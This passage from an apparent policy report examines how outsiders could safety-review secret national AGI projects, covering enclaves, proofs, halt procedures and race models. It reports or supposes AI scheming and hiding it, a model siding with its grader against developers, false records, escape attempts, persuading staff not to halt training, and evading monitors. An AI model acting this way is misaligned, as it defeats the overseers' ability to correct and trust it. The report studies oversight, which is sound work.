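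3. The enclave computes a hash of its software and signs it with a key that derives from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. Each side checks the signature. It also rebuilds the software from public code, or asks someone it trusts to do so, and confirms that the hashes match.
5. Each side uploads its program, along with the encrypted model or prompts. It can hide parts of the program, but an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, which cannot send data out.
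6. When both sides have approved the programs, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

Releasing only an agreed result limits how much a dishonest tester can steal. If that result is a count from 0 to 500, it has 501 possible values and can carry at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. Model weights of 2 terabytes contain 16 trillion bits. Letting the tester read the model's answers as well would release far more than 9 bits.

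Both sides have to trust that the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret, won't conspire with the computer's owner. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. A private auditor may accept these risks, but a foreign institute testing a government's model might not, because a government has more ways than a cloud company to pressure a manufacturer or tamper with hardware in its own building.

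#### Trials with OpenMined

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for such tests, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

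In 2026, two groups used the method on a secret model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops audits of AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, hacking and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own private set of prompts. AVERI decrypted and graded its test answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

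The trial also departed from the protocol. AVERI knowingly accepted that Google's program contained private components it could not inspect. Google supplied the model, the cloud computers and the service that verified the enclave's signature, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the protocol was meant to require. The model was small enough to run on one chip, while the largest models need many.

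In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research methods for secure AI evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for keeping a model or test confidential. CAISI does not seem to have reported a test of a classified model.

#### Speed and cost

Estimates of the extra computing required vary widely, partly because they are for different hardware. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for its H100 chip.

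Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a slower prototype at Cambridge. Its enclave used ordinary processors rather than graphics chips, which run AI models much faster. The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers).

| Hardware | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
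| Ordinary processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip without enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, but it slowed the processor by only about 10%. Most of the delay came from running without a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues think a finished version on suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

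The prototype also publishes a signed record linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test, so later users can check that they are using the model the auditors tested. A military commander could use such a record to confirm that nobody had replaced a tested model with a newer one.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can avoid relying on a chip manufacturer by proving mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. An evaluator then sends a question, and the developer returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof. The evaluator can check the proof to confirm that the committed weights produced the answer, but learns nothing else about the weights.

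Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Schnabl and colleagues say the approach is orders of magnitude slower than their own. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per question, a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days on the same hardware. Frontier models now have over a trillion parameters, at least 75 times as many.

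The developer also has to read each question to run the model, so this kind of proof does not keep the evaluator's test secret. For now, proofs would be more useful for settling a dispute about a few important answers than for a full evaluation.

| Design | What reviewers see | What the developer sees of the test | Who must be trustworthy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Most internal records | Potentially all of it | The evaluators | Months of expert time |
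| Supervised room | The product itself | Potentially all of it | The cleared staff and their supervisors | A permanent centre |
| Secure enclave | The agreed result, sometimes the answers | The visible parts of the program | The chip maker and the computer's owner | Legal agreements and code review |
| Cryptographic proof | Answers and proofs | Every question | The designers of the proof software | Very slow computation |

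### Questions that arise during a review

Enclaves and proofs work best when both sides know beforehand what they want to measure, but investigators often don't. METR's team found the false records at OpenAI only after asking for more transcripts. With an enclave, the developer would have to approve a new program for each new question. At the pace of the 2024 trial, preparing and approving ten follow-up tests would take about four and a half hours, and government lawyers would surely take longer.

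A fixed test may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Some warning signs may appear only during training. Apollo Research worries that a model could begin to scheme against its developer partway through, then learn to hide the signs before anyone tests the finished version. It wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, read the training data and examine how the developer responded to problems. MINT Research reports that in one of Apollo's experiments with OpenAI's o3 model, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time and a later version did so 87% of the time, an increase that testing either version alone would have missed.

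A state project could combine these methods by having a few cleared evaluators work inside it and investigate anything strange, while university scientists and foreign institutes run fixed tests through an enclave. The scientists would not need to see the model, but officials would have to let uncleared people learn the results.

### Secret results and the power to act

Officials may be unwilling to release even a nine-bit test result from an enclave. If it reveals that a model can break into power stations, a foreign intelligence service would want it too. Officials should therefore decide before the test which results will be secret and who will receive them.

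The recipient also needs the authority to act on the findings. A secret government project has no equivalent of the board committees in the White House Accord. Its agreement with the reviewers could require a named official to answer them in writing by a fixed date, and could require that a congressional committee receive the same findings. It could also forbid the project to deploy the model until the reviewers have reported.

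### A two-part report

Reviewers who cannot publish their evidence could write a classified technical annex for officials and cleared legislators, and a public statement of the review's scope, method, verdict and any dissent.

A hypothetical public statement about a review might read as follows. Five reviewers spent three weeks examining one version of a model, with access to the weights and logs but not the training data. They ran 40 tests for deception, 12 of which they designed after seeing the first results. Four reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support the project's claim that its monitors would catch sabotage. The fifth disagreed because she thought the tests were unrealistic. Officials removed two paragraphs from the statement, neither of which the reviewers considered important to the verdict.

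The annex would contain the prompts, the transcripts, the exact weaknesses and the full argument between the reviewers. Another cleared team could use it to repeat the tests.

The reviewers and officials should agree on the possible verdicts beforehand. Three would probably be enough: the evidence supports the safety case, does not support it, or does not settle the matter. Officials could remove secrets from the explanation, but they could not change the verdict or delay the statement past an agreed date.

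METR has already tried parts of this with private companies. In 2025, it read both the full and the redacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR told readers that it could not make that statement about Anthropic, which makes its earlier assurances more credible.

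A public verdict can still help an enemy. If reviewers say that a military model's monitors are unreliable, foreign hackers will know where to look, even without the details. It would be reasonable to delay the verdict briefly while engineers fix the flaw, as long as legislators get the annex immediately. If the engineers cannot fix it, officials will want to extend the delay, so the agreement should specify in advance who can refuse an extension.

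## Safety review in plans for a national AGI project

Rules about annexes and deadlines are useful only if a project's founders admit reviewers. Since 2024, several authors have described how the United States might build AGI as a national project, and they differ widely on who would check the work.

### Plans that leave review open

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* lists the recommendations this advisory body made to Congress in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the top one was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with help from the Pentagon. The recommendation does not mention safety tests, outside evaluators or who could stop the work. In another recommendation, the Commission asks the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether safety certifications for consumer products from China are reliable.

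A recommendation only a few sentences long can leave such matters to Congress. Still, the Manhattan Project is an odd model for anyone who wants outside review, because only the project's own physicists judged whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a national AGI project in June 2024 with a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-backed effort. A few hundred core researchers would work in a secure facility under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave.

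Safety is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a national AGI project. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because alignment tests look ambiguous, when they have just heard that China has stolen the weights. He wants a serious chain of command to make that choice, but does not say who in it would give independent advice. In a footnote, he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, because even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He also complains that hardly anyone has worked out the project's checks and balances.

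Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the AI laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. The closest existing program to a national AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025. In his order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he directed the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for scientific AI models and agents. The program aims to speed up scientific discovery rather than to build AGI.

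The Genesis order requires the department to vet users, follow classification and cybersecurity rules, and report to the president every year. It creates no outside body to check the models for dangerous behavior. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could not do this job, because its authority covers only nuclear facilities.

### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years, in April 2025. In their story, a defense contract requires clearances for staff who work on a leading company's models. The company sidelines or fires some people who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers.

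Someone later leaks a memo saying that the newest model is misaligned. In response, the government sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. Safety researchers tell the committee what they know, and it has to decide whether to keep using the model while China is only about two months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model and people lose control of AI. In the other, it slows down and the company brings in outside researchers.

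The story describes a plausible way for review to fail, though it is not evidence that this would happen. In it, the committee consists of the project's managers and sponsors, and it starts work only after the security rules have removed some of the people most likely to object.

### Plans with more detailed provisions

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) give safety review a larger role. They run Gladstone AI, which studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their plan would probably have the Energy Department supervise the project and companies do most of the technical work. Staff would work at remote sites, and security officers would monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones and laptops.

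Under this plan, several leaders would have to approve major decisions, each representing a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the AI. A full-time technical expert would be an ombudsman for AI control, with some authority over development and direct access to the project's leadership. Harris and Harris also want the project to work with organizations that specialize in auditing AI, but do not say what those organizations could see or block. They redacted parts of the published report, so some provisions may be secret.

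*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make such a project safer. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve the most dangerous steps. Separate teams would audit the project's safety practices and estimate its risks. She suggests recruiting board members from CAISI and independent research groups, including METR and Redwood Research.

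### Multinational designs

A multinational project could admit reviewers who answer to other governments. Aschenbrenner proposes an alliance including Britain, Japan and South Korea, partly because it would check the project's power. He models it on the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. Under a similar pact, allied governments could learn a lot about the project and still keep it secret from their citizens.

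Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a highly secure international consortium that would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English, though Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the group's work on the idea as unfinished.

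CERN is a poor precedent for secret work because its founding convention bars military research and requires it to make its results public. When some people feared that its new particle collider might create dangerous black holes, CERN published a safety analysis in 2008, which a committee of outside scientists reviewed and physicists anywhere could check for mistakes. A secret AI consortium could not allow such open review, but its treaty could give each member the right to send evaluators. British testers had no such right in 2026, when their access to American models depended on lobbying the White House.

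### The plans compared

"Silent" in this table means the plan has no provision on the point. The Aschenbrenner entry covers his chapter on the project, and CERN is included for comparison.

| Plan | Security | Who gets in | Who evaluates | Who can halt training | How dissent travels | What the public or allies learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
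| Aschenbrenner | Secure facility, extreme vetting, constant monitoring | A few hundred core researchers | Silent | An unspecified chain of command | Silent | Close allies may take part; silent on the public |
| *AI 2027* | Clearances | Cleared company staff | Company safety staff; outsiders in one ending | Committee of managers and officials | A leak, then a briefing to the committee | What the leak reveals |
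| Harris and Harris | Remote sites, vetting, surveillance of staff | Vetted staff, including some foreigners | Ombudsman; outside auditors in an unspecified role | Several leaders approve major steps; silent on who orders a halt | Directly to project leaders and overseers | As much as possible; details open |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Air-gapped data centers | Government staff, contractors and expert board members | Board, internal auditors, risk monitors | Any technical worker briefly; the board or the president for longer | A three-person panel, with an appeal | Possibly an inspector general's reports, without secrets |
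| CERN | Open civilian laboratory | Scientists from many countries | Outside scientists, among others | Council of member states | Open scientific debate | Published results |
| Genesis Mission | Vetting, classification and cybersecurity rules | Laboratory staff and approved partners | Silent on outside safety review | Silent | Silent, though the department has a general dissent process | Silent on safety findings |

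### Stopping a training run

Under the plan by Hastings-Woodhouse, even a junior technical worker could stop a training run:

1. The worker notices a possible extreme danger, such as a model trying to escape its training environment, and tells a designated contact.
2. The contact stops the run. Senior staff take turns in this role and stay away from the model while they hold it, so that the model cannot persuade them not to act.
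3. The worker justifies the halt to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
4. If the warning seems credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
5. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case.

The president could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through the same contact, because an air-gapped data center cannot have a remote off switch.

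The procedure is compatible with strict security because it needs nobody outside the building for the first hour. A spy who used it to sabotage the project with a one-hour halt every day would take away about 4% of its training time, plus the time needed to restart, and would soon attract attention. If even this is too risky, Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which workers request a pause and reviewers answer quickly.

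Compartments are a bigger problem, because a worker with the authority to stop a run may not know enough to recognize the danger. The plan partly deals with this by requiring technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever they increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. The reports go to project leaders, auditors and risk monitors, who could then connect observations from different teams.

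An urgent report could go through a version of CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Recipients would need technical advisers on call, because a fast report would help only if they understood it.

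### Votes before each stage

The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints in a model's development. These could come before the main training run, between that run and further training, before staff use the model for research, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case and the risk team would estimate the chance of each serious harm. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

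Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's appointments partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but wants Congress to make its votes binding. If the board had five members, with no more than three from one party, and a supermajority required four votes, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone.

When the nuclear board lost its quorum, the plants it oversees kept operating. A project that needed four votes to proceed would instead have to stop if vacancies left only three members. That would give the president a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people likely to vote yes.

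The plan would give board members the same access to sites, information and people as contractors working there. This is weaker than it sounds, because a contractor in a compartmentalized project might see only one part of the work. Congress would do better to copy the nuclear board's broader right of access. A board that could also refuse to approve the next stage until it got the documents it requested would be much harder to ignore than the nuclear board has been.

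The board would also have difficulty deciding how much risk to accept. If it accepted a separate 1% chance of disaster at each of 20 checkpoints, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The board would therefore need a risk limit for the whole project as well as for each checkpoint.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has an established method for estimating these risks, and that convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before the project can train them. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Her conclusion is consistent with these admissions, but it would probably make the plan unpopular with the officials most eager for a national project, who would want it in order to beat China.

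### Carrying dissent past managers

For less urgent disputes, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a process from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally experts outside the worker's chain of command, would review a technical objection and try to settle it. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the worker anonymous, and the worker could appeal. She also supports protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, because it is hard to prove that an uncertain AI risk is a "substantial and specific danger."

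Compartments would make anonymity difficult. If only six people could have seen the logs cited in a complaint, their manager might easily guess who had complained. The panel would also need permission to read those logs, which the plan does not explicitly grant.

Harris and Harris want overseers to talk directly and constantly to researchers, because they heard that some companies' policy teams filter what the government learns. They propose legal protection for researchers who disagree with their managers, and a duty to report problems. But their plan also has security officers monitoring staff communications. An officer who worked for the managers might read a researcher's complaint to the overseers. To prevent this, the project could have an inspector from outside management handle any monitoring of messages to the overseers.

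Their rule that several leaders approve major decisions also doesn't specify whether approval must be unanimous. If the leaders for strategy, security and AI control all had to agree, the control leader could block a dangerous training run, but if a majority were enough, the other two could outvote that person every time.

The plan is also inconsistent about openness. Harris and Harris want the United States to commit publicly to as much transparency and oversight as it can, partly to win allies. Yet they argue for building in remote places partly because public records requests and local government files could reveal too much. The project could reasonably keep building plans secret while publishing its rules, its spending and the results of safety votes, but Harris and Harris do not say where they would draw the line. They say the project would use too much electricity to hide from foreign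 governments, so it would gain little by hiding its existence from Americans.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single project think it would have more time for safety. Suppose three American companies are one month apart and China is nine months behind the leader. The leading company would lose its lead if it paused for more than a month, but if the three merged, they could pause for almost nine months before China caught up. Harris and Harris make a similar argument and want to set aside a large share of the project's computing power and staff for research on controlling AI.

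A merger could also bring safety researchers from rival companies into one team, with access to the best model and to one another's unpublished work. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Each additional project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous model.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether a merger would provide the extra time. China might respond to an American merger by combining its own projects or trying harder to steal the model weights. Bureaucracy could slow the American project down. And if officials had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder for them, even with a longer lead.

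Centralization would also leave fewer people outside the project with the skill and motive to expose misconduct. Forethought worries especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a small group while it appears to serve everyone. Rival developers would know how to look for this and would benefit from finding it. In August 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, and Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had been too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests.

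Outside evaluators also benefit from having several developers to study. UK AISI could single out Mythos 5 in its July 2026 hacking test only because the test covered several models. Evaluators who offend one company can still work with another, whereas a single national project could exclude its critics from frontier models altogether.

A single project could set up competing teams, as the government did with its nuclear laboratories, but those teams would still depend on the same officials for money. Having several projects would not guarantee scrutiny either, because the projects could not test one another's models if the government classified all of them and kept their staff apart.

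One of Forethought's suggestions is a central project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies. The companies could adapt and sell those models, and would probably be able to find some of the project's mistakes in the process. But they would not see the most advanced model, which is the one most likely to have new dangers.

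Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it could easily be wrong. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a longer pause. Even then, it would be safer for Congress to give the reviewers their powers before the merger, while the companies and their critics are still independent enough to insist on it.

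## Does secrecy help or harm safety on balance?

Congress would have less reason to give reviewers these powers if secrecy made AI projects safer. Daniel Kokotajlo once held roughly this view, because he expected openness to start a race that the least careful developer would win. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

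Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to automate its own research. He guessed that companies had new capabilities three to nine months before announcing them. The leaders of an AGI project would want to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down.

In a secret project, a few dozen people would have to align the AI and work out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Suppose a researcher proposes retraining the AI so that people can monitor its thoughts. The retraining would cost a lot, weaken the AI and possibly fail, and the AI seems to be behaving well. A small group of people who all want to finish the project could easily convince themselves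 not to do it.

Kokotajlo thinks that company leaders would tell the president about the project partly to protect themselves. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president could not judge the safety case himself, and each expert he consulted would be another possible leak.

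Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. They could find and fix many failures, but a single failure that led the AI to hide the problem could be catastrophic. His probability estimates for each kind of failure are very rough, add up to 95%, and include two undefined categories. He also worries about what happens if alignment succeeds, because whoever controlled an obedient superhuman AI could use it to take over the government or to avoid a trial for earlier recklessness.

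The argument about the number of reviewers is the most convincing part. As the reviewer-pool calculation suggested, losing reviewers matters most when a flaw is hard to find. His forecast of concealment looks less certain after 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents and gave some outside evaluators access. But they did so under public pressure that a classified project might not face.

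### His remedies and a reader's objection

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain benchmarks, it would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its safety case, invite comments, and let employees criticize the case online without approval. These measures would still keep the weights from terrorists. He estimates that they would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the safety case.

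In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, one reader objected that disclosure would help rival American companies. The rivals could use the leading company's internal results to choose the right research and raise money, and they could train their own models on its model's answers. The reader also worried that the companies best at keeping secrets might be the most careful, so a disclosure rule would hurt careful companies most. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already.

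In the essay, Kokotajlo answers that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, that China will learn the main facts by spying, and that the arguments in a safety case do not help anyone build AI faster. This answer is more convincing for China than for American competitors, who probably spy on one another less effectively.

History also gives some reason to doubt that rivals are already going as fast as they can. According to *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project and had approved a Soviet one in 1942, but he greatly increased its resources after Hiroshima. A public demonstration can evidently speed up a rival who already has the secret, although publishing a benchmark score makes a weaker impression than destroying a city.

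### How secrecy could make AI safer

Secrecy can slow copying by rivals, which gives the leading project more time to test its model or fix a flaw. But the project could instead use that time to build a more powerful model, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out which it is doing.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and a project's goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrived, so that a developer who stopped to take precautions would lose the race. His central concern was that competitors would accept a greater risk of catastrophe in order to go faster.

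Secrecy also keeps dangerous findings from people who would misuse them. A tester who discovers how to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon should tell the developer before anyone else.

People may also speak more honestly in private. The US Air Force relies on this after serious crashes, when it usually runs two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use their confidential statements to discipline them, so a pilot can admit to forgetting a checklist item. A separate board gathers evidence for the public, the courts and any disciplinary action. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements made to safety investigators.

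An AI project could use a similar arrangement. An engineer who ignored an alert could explain why in a confidential interview, while outside reviewers received the alert and the model's logs. The Air Force's practice doesn't justify hiding the whole accident, because the second board normally publishes the facts.

### A race in which the best score wins

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study whether rivals take more risks when they know about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

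Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

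| What each team knows | Safety level, up to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | *µ*/(*en*) for every team |
| Only its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* for the leader, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team |

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the three safety levels are 1, *x*/2 and *Δ*. The next table gives the risk of disaster for a close race, for an uneven one, and on average over all possible pairs of capabilities.

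| What each team knows | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.9 and 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 25% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Everyone's | 70% | 0% | 41.7% |

In the close race, a team that knows it is behind will drop all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because it would lose with anything higher. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.75. In the uneven race, knowing the other team's capability improves safety, because the leader can see that it will win even with full precautions, so it takes them.

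Secrecy does more harm than good on average here, but other values can reverse this. If *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, the risk is about 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know everyone's.

The zeros in the top row do not support classification, because they apply only when every team is ignorant of its own abilities, and classification cannot keep a team from knowing what it has built. Secrecy can at most move a race from the bottom row to the middle one. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can reduce trust between rivals, making them less likely to agree to slow down. *AI race*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, adds that spreading the idea that ignorance is safer might encourage a culture of secrecy.

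### A race in which luck matters

Real research involves luck, and the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the game to allow for this. They imagined two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and gave the first state this chance of winning:

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state's chance of winning is 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the earlier game.

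The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness. It is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capabilities, including their own, as to know only their own. But whether it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities depends on *m*. In the main simulation, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, sharing this knowledge was safer when *m* was below about 6, and keeping it private was safer above that.

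Rivals who know they are close will give up a great deal of safety if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, but they gain little by cutting precautions if a small lead matters little. States that know they are far apart also compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favor disclosure for new technologies whose progress is hard to predict, and more privacy near the end of a race.

The paper illustrates its results with history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of the American buildup. On the other hand, the Soviet Union showed its real ability when it launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months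 later. These cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen as illustrations.

The result would be hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the value of *m*. The game assumes that both states know it and that it never changes. If AI systems began to do most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly, and the race would become more decisive. That would strengthen the case for hiding exact capabilities from rivals. The game also leaves out spying and voluntary disclosure, because the states do not choose how much they know.

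Neither game includes outside reviewers who find flaws. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.9 gets it, whereas a real developer may believe it has reached 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6. In the two-team example, hiding capabilities reduces the average risk of disaster from 41.7% to 33.3%. Suppose the same secrecy also keeps out reviewers who would have caught a flaw, and that this flaw has a separate 12.5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 2/3 × 7/8, or 58.3%, the same as without secrecy.

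A project could avoid this trade-off by hiding its capabilities from rivals while showing them to cleared reviewers. The two games support hiding some facts from competitors in some races, but they give no reason to keep reviewers out.

### Whether the secrets would stay secret

The benefits of secrecy depend on keeping information from adversaries. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Germany and Japan, whose intelligence services heard only rumors. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, recounts how the project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union.

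Soviet intelligence learned of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the U.S. Army set up its bomb project. In April 1942, the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin because British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on a bomb.

Three spies later worked at Los Alamos without knowing about one another's spying. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, who passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. According to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021), historians confirmed a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. The project's officials were badly mistaken about how well they had kept the bomb secret. An internal history from 1944, quoted in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014),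 claimed that investigators had stopped any substantial information from getting out.

OSTI estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The historian John Earl Haynes, quoted in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, says the Soviets could skip the approaches that had failed in America. They still needed four years after the first American test to explode a nearly identical bomb. Publishing the design would presumably have helped them more than spying did, so secrecy may have delayed their bomb somewhat despite the serious leaks.

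The United States also suffered from German secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

AI companies have lost secrets too. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, the *New York Times* reported a year later. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing, for the benefit of China, trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. The following month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which could help them train their own models.

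None of these cases involved the theft of weights. They suggest that methods and abilities leak more easily than weights, although the most successful thefts may not have been discovered. A national project with better security would probably lose less than these companies did, but it would also attract more determined spies.

### Problems with the nuclear analogy

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are misleading in important ways. American officials try to keep every warhead safe, secure and under their control, while AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. The president also has an elected mandate and faces restraints that AI executives do not. Congress can impeach the president, the cabinet can start the removal process under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch.

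A secret government project would remove some of these differences, since an elected president would control it and it would not sell its model to the public. But Congress cannot impeach a president over a project it does not know about, and officers cleared for only one part of the project may not know enough to recognize an illegal order.

Gibbons also cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI is harder to contain than a warhead, which does not try to escape. She recommends regulating every developer rather than increasing secrecy, with stricter testing environments and, where necessary, delayed releases.

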